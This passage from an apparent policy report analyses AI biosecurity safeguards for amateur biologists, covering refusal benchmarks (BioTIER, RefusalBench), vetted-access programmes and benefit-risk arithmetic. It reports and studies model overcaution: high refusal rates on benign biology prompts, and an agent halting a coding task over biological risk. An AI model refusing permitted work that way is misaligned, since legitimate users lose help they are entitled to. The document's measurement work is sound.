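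The angriest criticism came within weeks of the launch, in *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post published by Cremieux. An anonymous biologist wrote it while Fable 5 was unavailable because of a US export control order. The biologist feared that governments would take Anthropic's warnings at face value and require the same restrictions on every new model, which would stop people from asking about their own health or coursework.

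The biologist's main argument in the essay is that almost all technology can do harm, so those who want to restrict a particular technology should have to show, with data rather than an imagined catastrophe, that its dangers are unusually large compared with its benefits. The US government once controlled cryptography as a munition, and few people remember that now because the controls didn't last.

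Anthropic would have trouble meeting that standard, since even the largest laboratory trial found no clear effect of AI on novices. But the standard works best for harms that appear gradually and can be repaired. Regulators can learn from a few car accidents, but waiting for an epidemic is much riskier. The opposite standard, that a company prove a model harmless before anyone uses it, would be just as hard to meet. The dispute is therefore partly about whether it is worse to block harmless questions or to answer dangerous ones.

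The biologist also argues that intelligence alone can't speed up biology very much, because researchers must still run slow experiments on complex organisms. Progress should therefore be gradual enough for society to respond as problems appear. The Massachusetts trial gives this some support, because good answers on a screen did not reliably lead to results in the lab. But the trial also weakens the essay's claim about AI saving millions of lives.

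Another complaint is that outsiders can't inspect the tests behind the safeguards. The biologist doubts that a multiple-choice virology exam measures danger, and asks what the other tests contain and how Anthropic grades them. These are reasonable questions. Publishing the tests in full could spread dangerous information, but independent specialists could examine them privately and report on their quality.

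Because the risk tests are secret, the biologist examined BioMysteryBench, a test of biological data analysis that Anthropic had released, and found apparent mistakes within an hour. One question asked which human organ a dataset came from, although the genes seemed to belong to a mouse. If the errors are real, they are embarrassing, but they are only indirect evidence about the risk tests. The biologist relied partly on another AI model to check the answers and concedes that some of the criticisms may be wrong.

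The August update met the essay's most concrete fear, about health and coursework. It left the objection about research untouched.

### One harmful question in 10,000

Even an accurate classifier will mostly block innocent people if harmful requests are rare. Suppose that people ask a model 1,000,000 biology questions, of which 100 are harmful, and that the classifier wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. There are 999,900 harmless questions, so it blocks 9,999 of them. If it also catches 95 of the 100 harmful ones, it blocks 10,094 questions in all, and more than 99% of those blocks are mistakes. (All these numbers are invented. Fable 5's rate for schoolbook questions at launch was far above 1%.)

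A block is therefore very weak evidence against the person who asked. If each person asked one question, a company that suspended everyone its classifier blocked would suspend about 105 innocent people for each person who made a harmful request.

Whether such a classifier is too strict depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, as well as how often it happens. In this example, the classifier is worth having if stopping one harmful request prevents more harm than 105 wrongful refusals cause. If each wrongful refusal wastes a minute, all 9,999 waste about 167 hours, or roughly a month of one person's working time. Preventing even a small chance of an epidemic would easily justify that loss.

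Other assumptions weaken the case for blocking. If one in 1,000 of the wrongly refused people gives up on a health question whose answer would have sent them to a doctor, about ten people miss care they needed. Blocking a harmful request also achieves little if the person couldn't have used the answer or can find it elsewhere. A fallback to a capable second model reduces the harm of a wrongful refusal, but it may also reduce the protection against misuse.

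Where to draw the line depends on what blocking more or less would change. If Anthropic replaced the classifier in the example with a block on all biology, it would stop the remaining five harmful questions but wrongly refuse 989,901 more, or about 198,000 for each harmful question stopped. Someone could think the classifier's ratio of 105 to one is acceptable and 198,000 to one is absurd. That is roughly the argument for what Anthropic did in August, provided the narrower classifier still catches nearly all the harmful requests.

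The total also doesn't show how many people are refused, or how often. Those 9,999 refusals would be a minor nuisance if each fell on a different person, but if they fell on about 100 people whose hobby resembles research, each would be refused about a hundred times and would find the model close to useless.

### BioTIER and its middle category

Counting wrongful refusals requires questions that a model ought to answer. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), built at SecureBio, pairs such questions with ones that a public model ought to refuse. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 542 questions by hand, and each question had to pass three rounds of expert review.

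The questions fall into three categories:

| Category | Questions | Who should get an answer, according to SecureBio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Nobody, apart from specially vetted safety testers |
| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | 149 | Verified researchers with institutional oversight |
| Related Biology | 144 | Everyone |

Marshall and colleagues put the questions to 52 models from ten developers, ten times each, and had three other AI models judge whether each reply contained what the user had asked for. They gave each model two scores, the share of questions in the first two categories that it refused and the share of Related Biology questions that it answered.

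The refusal scores ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%. The answer scores were much closer together, and most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest refusal score but also the lowest answer score of 76.3%, so it declined about 34 of the 144 harmless questions. The newest Claude model Marshall and colleagues discuss is Opus 4.8, so the results don't cover Fable 5's launch.

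Most of the wrongful refusals involved harmless questions on risky subjects, such as general facts about bioweapons or laboratory safety. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* interprets this as a sign that the models misjudge where danger begins rather than simply blocking all biology. These refusals are therefore a bigger problem for a community lab's volunteer safety officer, whose job consists largely of harmless questions on risky subjects, than for someone studying photosynthesis.

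Marshall and colleagues would allow a model to answer the 149 questions in the middle category for a verified scientist, but not for the public, amateurs included. BioTIER therefore counts an answer to any of them as a failure. A model that refused every question in the most dangerous category and answered every one in the middle category would score 63% (249 of 398). It would rank below models on the refusal chart that had answered some of the most dangerous questions. Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.4%, so it must have refused at least 90% of the middle category.

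SecureBio's judgement may well be right, since the middle category covers subjects such as detailed methods for engineering viruses, which the 2013 survey suggests few hobbyists need. But "institutional oversight" excludes a retired virologist working alone, and possibly a community lab with its own safety committee. A company would lose points for helping such people. Publishing separate refusal scores for the two categories would let readers see whether a company with a low score was careless about catastrophic risks or willing to help amateurs.

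BioTIER also shows how quickly access can change. In July, Marshall and colleagues repeated the test on four models they had first tried in May. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 73.5% of the questions it should refuse, up from 45.5%, while its answers to harmless questions hardly changed. GPT-5.5 refused fewer of them than before, down from 67.2% to 52.3%, and so did xAI's Grok 4.20. Only Opus 4.8's refusal rate stayed the same. An amateur who relies on a model for a long project can't assume that it will answer the same questions next month.

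Marshall and colleagues cite Gemini as evidence that a company can tighten its safeguards without hurting legitimate users. The result is encouraging, but the harmless questions tend to be shorter and more conceptual than the dangerous ones, so the test could miss harm to detailed practical work. The test also records only whether a model answered, not whether the answer was correct or useful.

The results give some support to another of the anonymous biologist's arguments, that restricting American models achieves little when Chinese ones are available. Every model with freely downloadable weights refused fewer than half of the questions that BioTIER says a public model should refuse. SecureBio accepts that strict safeguards on a few closed models offer little practical security in that situation. The biologist concludes that restrictions are mostly futile, whereas SecureBio wants all developers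 to adopt a common minimum. Otherwise, the strictest models will keep blocking lay users' questions for the sake of protection that other models undermine.

### RefusalBench and the trouble with a single rate

A high refusal rate can mean that a model recognises danger or that it refuses nearly everything. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) presents a test designed to distinguish the two. It has 47 tasks in computational protein design, each written in three versions, for 141 prompts in all. The three versions involve the same kind of work on different proteins: an ordinary human protein in the benign version, one from a more hazardous microbe in the borderline version, and a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism in the dual-use version. If a model refuses one version of a task and answers another, the protein is probably the reason.

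In May 2026, 19 models each received every prompt five times. Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The model with the highest rate refused 95.3% of the dual-use prompts, but also 91.5% of the benign ones.

Weidener and colleagues use Youden's J to measure how well a model tells the versions apart. It is the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the refusal rate on benign prompts. A model that refused every dual-use prompt and no benign ones would score 1, and one that refused both equally often would score 0.

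| Model | Benign prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | Youden's J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model with the highest refusal rate | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |

Grok 4.20 ranked first on this measure but seventh by overall refusal rate. A tighter safeguard can do harm with no benefit, at least on this test. Claude Opus 4.5 already refused every dual-use prompt, so Claude Opus 4.7 could not refuse more of them, but it refused more than twice as many benign ones.

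Of the refusals from Anthropic's models, 99.8% gave the same general reason, safety policy. Weidener and colleagues think this points to a filter that applies fixed rules rather than case-by-case assessment. The refusal rate also depended heavily on the task. Even with harmless human proteins, the models refused 10% of requests to predict a protein's structure and 84% of requests to design an enzyme.

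Youden's J is a better summary than the refusal rate, but it rests on the value judgement that a percentage point of wrongful refusals is exactly as bad as a percentage point of missed dual-use requests. Opus 4.5 refused 18.3 percentage points more of the dual-use prompts than Grok 4.20 did, and 29.9 points more of the benign ones. If real users sent 10,000 benign requests for every dual-use one, Opus would wrongly refuse about 16,000 more benign requests for each additional dual-use request it refused. Someone who feared a catastrophe enough might still prefer Opus, and its lower J wouldn't prove them wrong.

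It also isn't obvious that a model should refuse the dual-use prompts, which Weidener and colleagues wrote as legitimate research requests. A scientist developing a treatment for a toxin would consider a refusal of the dual-use version an error, but it is scored as a success in J. Weidener and colleagues tested clearly harmful requests separately, with 15 prompts that any well-designed model should refuse. Eight of the 19 models refused at least 95% of these, and three refused almost none. Weidener and colleagues work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and are mainly concerned with automated research systems, in which one refusal can halt a whole project, so they have good reason to notice wrongful refusals and perhaps to weigh them heavily.

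The two tests can give opposite impressions of the same model. GPT-5.5 answered at least about 98% of BioTIER's harmless questions but refused 58% of RefusalBench's, probably because many of BioTIER's are general questions while RefusalBench's are detailed requests for design work. GPT-5.5 would therefore answer most of a student's questions but refuse most requests from an amateur protein designer.

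Neither test used questions collected from amateurs, whose practical problems often fall between the two. Both also rely heavily on a division between answers and refusals, and real replies don't always fit either category. Weidener and colleagues found that half of the 18 leading models often gave hedged, incomplete help with dual-use prompts. A beginner may think such an answer is complete, while an expert can usually see what it leaves out. If the missing part is a safety precaution, the beginner would have been better off with an open refusal.

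## Vetted access: who may use the less restricted models

OpenAI and Anthropic offer vetted access to models that answer dual-use biology questions the public versions block, and both reserve their strongest biology models for organisations they have checked. An amateur's chance of getting access therefore depends mostly on belonging to an organisation that can sign a contract.

### How OpenAI vets an organisation

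OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research programme loosens the safeguards on its main models, while a second programme covers GPT-Rosalind, a separate model that OpenAI considers its most capable for life science research. According to OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, applicants to the first programme need a verifiable identity and organisational affiliation, and authority to apply on the organisation's behalf. Their research must fit the organisation's mission, and they must be willing to supply more documents if OpenAI asks, before or after approval.

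An approved organisation may use the programme only for the work it described in its application. OpenAI allows many kinds of work, including vaccine development, data analysis, biosafety and "institutionally supervised scientific education", but the institution has to authorise all of it.

The organisation also promises to guard against insiders misusing their legitimate access, through channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and a named person who watches for insider threats and oversees use of the programme. Applicants tick the statements that apply to them, so it is unclear whether OpenAI would approve an organisation that couldn't tick them all.

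After approval, the organisation does much of the monitoring. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours about any suspected misuse or unauthorised access. If someone uses the organisation's access in breach of the terms and an outsider makes a claim against OpenAI, the organisation must pay the damages and legal fees, and the clause sets no upper limit. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund whenever it thinks safety or its business requires it.

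Approval is unlikely to remove every restriction. According to OpenAI's mid-2025 help page, *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, approved institutions got more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but the models still blocked anything associated with weapons and the company kept watching for abuse. That program was only for institutions that already had service agreements with OpenAI. Under Trusted Access, an organisation with no existing agreement, such as a small lab, can at least apply and accept the standard one.

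The conditions for GPT-Rosalind are stricter. OpenAI's *Request access* describes the model as a research preview for institutions whose work has a clear public benefit, such as improving public health or strengthening biodefence. The institutions need enterprise-grade security and must limit access to people with an approved need for the model. The person applying goes through a government ID check. OpenAI may still turn a suitable institution away because the release is small.

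### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that it had enrolled the first participants in a programme, set up with the US government, to let life science professionals use its Mythos-class models. A month later, when it released Fable 5.1, it expected to open enrolment to scientists soon. The programme appears to have become the Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, but not Fable, with safeguards that Anthropic describes as "more permissive for biology-related work".

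Anthropic describes the programme as one for "life science professionals" and makes its newest Mythos model available to "vetted organizations". These descriptions don't make clear whether a professional has to be employed as one, whether a qualified person can apply alone, or what part the US government plays in choosing participants. A retired microbiologist could reasonably think they qualify under the first description but not the second.

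Anthropic also keeps records that help it spot misuse. These matter in biology because each request in a dangerous project can look harmless on its own. Under its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, Anthropic began in June to store users' prompts and the models' responses for 30 days, even for business customers whose agreements had previously exempted them from storage. It later let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 without storage while it built a system that keeps the data under the customer's control.

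### A community lab, a patient and a student team

The table applies the terms of OpenAI's Trusted Access to three imaginary applicants: a community lab that is incorporated as a non-profit and has a volunteer safety officer, a patient who studies their own illness and isn't affiliated with an institution, and a university iGEM team supervised by a professor.

| OpenAI's condition | Community lab | Patient researcher | Student team |
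| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An affiliation OpenAI can verify | Yes | No | Yes, the university |
| Authority to sign | Yes, a director | No organisation to sign for | Someone at the university, probably not the supervisor |
| A purpose within the institution's mission | Yes, for classes and approved projects | No | Yes, as supervised education |
| Insider-risk controls | Some | No | Probably, through the university |
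| Indemnity | Possible, but a threat to a small budget | No organisation to provide it | The university decides |

The main difficulty for community labs is supervision. Insiders at a drug company are employees, whereas at a community lab they could be anyone who pays the monthly fee. Genspace's directors evaluate each new member's project, so the lab could fairly claim to authorise the work. BUGSS would rather not review every experiment, and MakeHaven exercises no editorial control over its members' science. Both would have to supervise their members more closely, at least when they used the model.

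A lab could solve much of this by giving access to two or three long-standing volunteers, who would put other members' questions to the model. The named overseer could then track their use of it. Beginners would have to explain their experiments to a person first, which is good for safety, but they would lose the round-the-clock help that makes a chatbot attractive.

Indemnity is harder to solve, because a lab funded by class fees could lose everything if one member broke the terms. Its directors might sensibly decline to sign. Some members may already have vetted access through day jobs in professional labs, but OpenAI's terms tie that access to the employer's approved research, so they couldn't use it for an evening project.

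The lab has a much weaker case for GPT-Rosalind, because few volunteer groups have enterprise-grade security. The lab might fit Anthropic's phrase "vetted organizations", but its members don't work there as professionals, and Anthropic's short descriptions don't mention community labs.

A patient who does research can prove their identity but little else that OpenAI asks for. Founding a one-person organisation would technically satisfy the affiliation rule but defeat its purpose, because the patient would be monitoring themselves for misuse. The realistic route is to work with a university, as Paul Conyngham did with the University of New South Wales on a cancer vaccine for his dog. The university could include the patient's project in its own application, though OpenAI doesn't say whether an institution may extend its access to an outside collaborator.

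Anthropic's programme probably excludes most patients too, unless they are biologists. An unaffiliated patient can still use the public models, which now answer most questions about symptoms and lab results. The restrictions become a problem later, when a patient who has learned a good deal wants help designing a treatment.

The student team has the best chance of getting access, because OpenAI lists supervised education among its approved uses. But a professor usually can't sign a contract for the university, so the application would go through a legal office, and a slow negotiation could outlast the team's season. The supervisor could cite iGEM's check-in as evidence that someone outside the university also reviews unusual work.

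OpenAI waives the indemnity for government bodies that are legally barred from agreeing to one, including many American state universities. A large state university could therefore avoid a liability that a volunteer-run community lab would have to accept.

A high school team would find the process much harder, because its supervisor is a teacher and its school is unlikely to have anyone responsible for insider threats. OpenAI's terms don't mention schools, so it is unclear whether "institutionally supervised" education was meant to include them.

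### Cheaper access with the same restrictions

Anthropic also gives scientists free or discounted use of its models, which can be worth thousands of dollars, but the scientists face the same safeguards and refusals as everyone else. When the company expanded these programs in August, it still limited biology and chemistry researchers to Opus-class models.

One of the schemes, Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026), is only for principal investigators, the scientists who lead research groups. They must work at an accredited university or a non-profit research institute. Once Anthropic has verified an investigator, they can add members of their lab, up to 25 seats in all. A standard seat is free for a year instead of $20 a month, and a premium seat costs $15 instead of $100. Anthropic promises a decision on most applications within five to seven business days.

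A community lab might argue that it is a non-profit research institute and that its director is "equivalent" to a principal investigator. The argument could easily fail, because Anthropic has sole discretion and most such labs mainly teach. If accepted, a lab with ten standard seats would save a useful but modest $2,400 over the year. For an individual, the full price of a seat is well below what community labs charged for membership in 2013. The safeguards are probably a bigger obstacle than the price for many amateurs.

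The AI for Science programme is more open. It offers up to $50,000 in credits per project. In an August announcement, Anthropic invited "any researcher" to apply. The official rules it updated that month let individuals enter if they are at least 18 and don't live in certain countries, including China, Russia and Iran. Every application goes through a biosecurity assessment.

An older Anthropic help page describes the credits as being for researchers "attached to research institutions". The newer rules are a better guide to who may apply, but the help page gives some idea of who is likely to receive credits. It lists the team's credentials among the criteria, so an unaffiliated patient, who would have few, can apply but doesn't have much chance of success.

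Patient groups received a more direct invitation in July, when Anthropic (2026) called for applications for rare disease research. Clinical Research News' *Anthropic Announces Rare Disease Research Claude Grants* (2026) reports that one of the two tracks was meant to bring together clinical researchers, patient organisations and data scientists. Winners could use Opus or other public models that Anthropic had approved for biology. A patient who knows a disease intimately but lacks scientific credentials could contribute through a patient organisation.

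Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) lists 20 partners in the programme. A foundation that knows the patients and scientists in its field could check applicants more easily than an AI company can. The foundation might eventually vouch for people as well as help them get credits, though Anthropic hasn't announced this.

### Complaints from small labs and individual researchers

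In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a discussion on OpenAI's community forum, some scientists with good affiliations say they can't get vetted access either. Nobody has verified who they are or what they asked the models, and satisfied users rarely start such threads. The complaints can't show how common the problem is, but they describe a kind of applicant that the rules seem to overlook.

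The person who began the discussion says OpenAI's coding tool was left to work overnight before an August deadline and stopped with a message about biological risk. The writer worries that the policy will widen the gap between well-funded institutions and researchers in countries such as Brazil. A self-described virologist in Taiwan reports paying for a personal subscription and having no institutional account to apply through, because the university can't afford one. The blocked question was whether acidity changes inside infected cells.

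Another writer, who claims to speak for small university labs, says that paying for a personal account is the most common arrangement in the life sciences. The thread contains no evidence for that. If it is even fairly common, OpenAI's rule excludes people because of how they pay as well as who they are. A respectable university may have no interest in signing a contract for one virologist.

The most constructive suggestion comes from a doctoral student in immunology, who proposes that OpenAI verify individuals once a year through a background check, proof of work in biology, an automatic search for publications and a questionnaire. This would help the virologist in Taiwan and perhaps a retired virologist working alone, but it would do little for a self-taught patient, who has no transcript or publications to show.

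### What an affiliation requirement achieves

The best argument for requiring users to belong to an institution is that someone other than the user is then responsible. A university can confirm that a person works there, explain what the project is for and discipline a member who breaks the rules. It also has a reason to supervise, because it could lose money and its reputation. Checking one organisation takes less work than checking each of its scientists, and OpenAI has somebody to call if a request looks strange.

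An affiliation shows much less about a person's intentions than about their identity and job. The FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters worked for the US Army, which could easily have confirmed both. OpenAI evidently recognises this problem, since it would not need insider-risk controls if it trusted everyone at an approved institution.

Vetting can reduce risk even if it is poor at detecting bad intentions, because it admits few people. Suppose one person in a million would use a model to cause a biological disaster. A public of 100 million would include about 100 such people. If approved scientists were no better or worse than everyone else, the expected number among 10,000 of them would be 0.01. Adding 1,000 amateurs chosen at random would raise it only to 0.011.

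But amateurs who apply wouldn't be a random sample, and an easier route might attract the people the checks are meant to keep out. If all 100 applied as individuals and the checks stopped 99 of them, one would get in, which is 100 times the expected number among the approved scientists. The figures are invented, but they show why a company might welcome amateurs in principle and still refuse to open an individual route until it had a very good check. They also suggest that the check matters more than the affiliation. Known members of an established community lab, vouched for by people who have worked beside them, may be safer to admit than strangers who apply on company letterhead.

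### The five cases Anthropic reported in September 2026

Anthropic's September threat report on possible weapons-related use of its models offers mixed evidence on how useful affiliations are for vetting users, because the people it blocked were scientists. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, citing *The New York Times*, reports that the researchers hid their locations and disguised the purpose of their work. Some requests came through a platform that served many life scientists, including virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions.

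The report showed that trained people had used Claude for sensitive work while concealing important facts, which Anthropic considered enough to close their accounts, but it didn't establish that any of them wanted to make a weapon. In one case, a scientist had asked for help with a grant proposal to modify a virus and study traits such as how easily it spreads. Such research can have a legitimate purpose, and Anthropic couldn't determine whether the researchers' ultimate aims were benign or malicious. Five cases that Anthropic chose to publish also aren't enough to tell how often this happens, or how the number compares with misuse by untrained people.

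Concealment is some evidence of bad intent, but it can have an innocent explanation. A scientist in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude has a reason to hide their location even if they only want to write a grant application. Disguising the purpose of the work is more worrying, though a researcher who had been wrongly refused many times might misdescribe an honest project to get an answer.

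Vetted access could make it easier to interpret a user's attempts to hide the purpose of their requests. If legitimate researchers can declare their purpose and get help, they have less reason to hide it, and anyone who still does deserves more suspicion. This works only for people who are eligible to apply. A trained amateur with no institution has no approved way to explain an unusual project, so a company that sees only the requests has a harder time telling that person from someone evasive.

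The cases weigh against treating institutional affiliation as proof of good character. They also support OpenAI's requirement that each customer monitor its own users, since approving an account is little help if nobody knows who is using it. They don't show that affiliation rules are useless, because Anthropic hadn't vetted these users and they had evaded its ordinary controls.

### The older practice of screening DNA customers

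Companies that make DNA to order had to decide how to treat customers without an institutional affiliation long before AI companies did. They check both the customer and the order. US government guidance from 2010 advised them to record the buyer's institution if there was one. If there wasn't, it advised them to ask more questions, but not to reject the order automatically. The 2023 revision still reserved the closest checks on a customer's legitimacy for orders that raise concern.

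That approach excludes fewer amateurs than an affiliation requirement. Someone without an institution may have to answer questions about an order, but isn't automatically refused. The supplier can also judge each order separately, whereas an AI company that approves a user allows many possible requests at once. An AI company could copy the DNA suppliers by approving an individual for a single described project, much as iGEM's check-in approves a particular organism for a team.

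Community labs have made themselves easier to check by having the organisation handle materials, as BUGSS does with its written approvals and inventory. The supplier can then deal with a lab that has a name, an address and a person in charge, rather than a stranger at home. This arrangement would also suit vetted access, provided the AI company accepted a community lab as an organisation.

US rules on screening DNA orders have depended more on the buyer's funding than on who the buyer is. A 2024 White House framework would have required researchers with federal money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened orders and customers. In May 2025 a presidential order called for a revised version within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one. The framework would not have applied to a community lab funded by class fees, but the lab's supplier would probably have screened the order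 anyway, because the same companies sell to universities.

The British government published voluntary screening guidance for DNA suppliers in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening mandatory, but it needed approval from the European Parliament and national governments to take effect. At the end of 2025, no general law in force in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union required DNA suppliers to check every customer. The American and European rules were both under revision, so this may have changed during 2026.

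## Ways to count lay benefit alongside misuse risk

DNA suppliers look at a customer and an order, iGEM's reviewers read about a whole project, and a chatbot's classifier processes little more than one conversation. The information each check uses affects how much good or harm it can predict, and the records kept affect what anyone can learn afterwards. The table's last column covers only mistaken refusals, because a mistaken approval could hurt almost anyone, whoever gave it.

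| Case | What someone reviews | Who reviews it | Benefit on record | Who loses from a mistaken refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Community lab | New members, organisms and chemicals | A safety officer or the directors | Classes and a few inventions | The member |
| iGEM | The whole project | Outside professionals and a safety committee | Medals, start-ups and alumni numbers | The student team |
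| Do-it-yourself insulin system | Nothing, if patients build it for themselves | Nobody | Time at healthy glucose levels, from a controlled trial | Nobody, since there is no refusal |
| DNA order | The customer and the order | The supplier | The sale | The customer |
| Public AI model | A request and the text around it | An automated classifier | How often harmless requests get an answer | The user |
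| Vetted access | An organisation and its purpose | The AI company, then the organisation | The purpose stated in the application | People without an eligible organisation |

The insulin system has the best evidence of benefit and is the only case without a gatekeeper. Researchers ran a trial of it to find out whether it worked. Reviewers in the other cases are mostly looking for danger, so their records contain much less information about benefit.

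Reviewers also lose little when they wrongly refuse a request. A supplier that turns away an honest customer loses one sale, and an AI company that wrongly refuses a student may lose a subscription. But a mistaken approval that led to a disaster could ruin either one. Unless someone records how refusals harm other people, even a careful reviewer has reason to refuse too often.

### The basic sum

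The expected benefit of AI help is the number of legitimate users, times the chance of success that the help adds for each of them, times the value of a success. Expected harm is the same calculation for malicious users, with the loss from a successful attack in place of the value:

Net benefit = (N × u × V) − (M × w × L)

N is the number of legitimate users, u is the increase in each user's chance of success from AI, and V is the value of one success. M is the number of malicious users, w is the increase in their chance of success from AI, and L is the resulting loss. If AI raises a beginner's chance from 10% to 15%, for example, u is 5 percentage points.

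Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model helps 1,000,000 legitimate users with moderately advanced biology. It raises each one's chance of finishing a project by 5 percentage points, and a finished project is worth $200. The expected benefit is $10 million. Suppose also that 10 users want to cause an epidemic that would do $500 billion of damage, and that the model's help raises each one's chance of success by one in a million. The expected harm is $5 million, so the expected benefit exceeds it by $5 million.

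The least certain number is w. If it is ten times higher, at one in 100,000, the expected harm rises to $50 million and exceeds the unchanged benefit to lay users by $40 million.

The verdict changes at a w of two in a million, and no experiment could measure a chance that small. By the rule of three, researchers would need 1.5 million attempts without a success to show that the chance was below two in a million, and they could never ethically allow those attempts. Trials use harmless stand-ins instead, and someone has to judge how well the results apply to a real attack.

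The result also depends on the value assigned to each success. If the average finished project were worth $2,000, the benefit would be $100 million, which exceeds even the higher estimate of harm. A figure of $200 may be about right for a class project, but it is far too low for a patient who gets the correct diagnosis. Researchers can study lay benefits safely, so they could estimate the benefit more precisely even if w remains a guess.

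AI companies can also choose something between full help and none. Suppose that a narrow block costs legitimate users 20% of their benefit and prevents 80% of the harm. In millions of dollars, the results are:

| Policy | Net benefit if w is one in a million | Net benefit if w is one in 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No block | 10 − 5 = 5 | 10 − 50 = −40 |
| Narrow block | 8 − 1 = 7 | 8 − 10 = −2 |
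| Full block | 0 | 0 |

The narrow block is the best policy at the lower estimate and only $2 million worse than the best policy at the higher one, so a company that doesn't know which estimate is right risks little by choosing it. But this holds only if the block is precise. The model with the highest refusal rate in RefusalBench refused 91.5% of benign prompts and 95.3% of dual-use ones. If a block cut benefit by the first rate and harm by the second, it would leave a net benefit of about $0.6 million at the lower estimate, hardly better than a full block.

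Adding up benefits and risks across all users can also mislead. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) reports a discussion in which some participants worried that chatbots spread basic abilities to more people, while others worried that specialised biological tools make skilled people more capable. Novices and experts differ in number, in what AI adds to their abilities and in the damage they could do, so a policy could pass a benefit-risk test for one group and fail it for the other.

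### A small chance of a very large loss

The $5 million expected harm in the example averages a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $500 billion epidemic with a much larger chance of no harm. A country can easily absorb a $5 million loss, but nobody can compensate the people an epidemic kills. Someone could therefore reasonably refuse to average the two outcomes and instead set a limit on the chance of catastrophe that applies however much hobbyists benefit.

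A ceiling like this fits Pannu and colleagues' view that evaluators should deal with pandemic-scale harms first. It would also leave most biology unrestricted, because help with photosynthesis or baker's yeast adds almost nothing to the chance of a pandemic. But to know whether it had stayed below the ceiling, a company would still need to estimate w, which is the hardest measurement problem.

The usual reply is that restrictions also lead to deaths and lost knowledge, which people overlook because nobody estimates them. When the US government banned funding for some pathogen research in July 2026, the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) said the ban would impede the response to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer facilities and training rather than take "the risk of prohibiting research" (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’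 gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Prohibition can also make a catastrophe more likely if it delays a vaccine.

An earlier suspension gives some idea of how much research restrictions can stop. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on the new US policy reprinted by the Chinese news site Huxiu, says that 40 projects officials halted in 2025 remain suspended. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Officials also stopped some antibody research. These figures count halted work but don't show how many cures or lives the country lost.

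The reply is stronger for professional laboratories than for amateurs, who do little pandemic research. When a company restricts AI help, lay people lose other things, such as an earlier diagnosis or the chance to learn. These losses are real, but few would leave a country without a defence against an epidemic.

### The 2016 assessment of gain-of-function research

A decade ago, US officials tried to formally weigh the risks and benefits of gain-of-function experiments, which give an organism new or stronger abilities. Most of these experiments are routine, but controversy arose after two groups made a bird flu virus transmissible between mammals. Accidents at federal laboratories in 2014 added to the concern, although they didn't involve gain-of-function experiments. The government paused new funding for some work on influenza, SARS and MERS, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) then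 paid a company, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government, guided the assessment. Its working group described the results in NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), a draft dated 6 May. The full board met on 24 May to finalise the draft, according to NSABB's *Meeting Summary* (2016).

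Gryphon couldn't estimate how often laboratory accidents start outbreaks, so it mostly compared an accident involving an altered virus with the same accident involving an unaltered one. The working group warned that such ratios are hard to interpret. If an accident has a 1 in a billion chance of starting an outbreak, a tenfold increase still leaves it at only 1 in 100 million. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, doubling it matters a great deal. The results also depended on the comparison virus. Gryphon compared altered pandemic flu with the 1918 strain, which is already so dangerous that almost any change to it looked minor.

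The assessment of benefits was weaker still. Gryphon examined what the experiments could contribute and whether safer methods could do the same, but did not estimate how likely or how large each benefit would be. NSABB's working group concluded that the risks and benefits of a proposed project could not be compared directly. Some useful distinctions were still possible, however. For example, experiments that help seasonal flu vaccine strains grow offered benefits that no alternative could match, while work on pandemic flu offered few such benefits.

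Evaluators of AI could likewise ask whether lay users could get the benefit some other way. They could answer this without assigning dollar values, and the answer would separate a student with a good textbook from an isolated amateur with an unusual problem. But the 2016 assessment has no estimates for amateurs, because it covered only the kinds of laboratory that the federal government traditionally funds.

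The draft also lists values that a sum of benefits and risks leaves out. One is fairness in who benefits and who bears the risk. A hobbyist who gets help with an experiment gets the whole benefit, while the neighbours share the risk of an accident. Another is respect for people's choices. Nobody can ask every member of the public to consent to a risk, so the draft suggests that representatives may have to decide for them, in public and with a duty to explain their decisions.

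### Current rules for research and AI

The policy in United States Government (2026) replaces earlier US rules on dual-use research and ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The term covers work that is likely to produce one of seven outcomes, such as making a disease agent spread more easily, and that could have serious consequences for society. For this category, officials have in effect decided in advance that the benefits aren't worth the risks.

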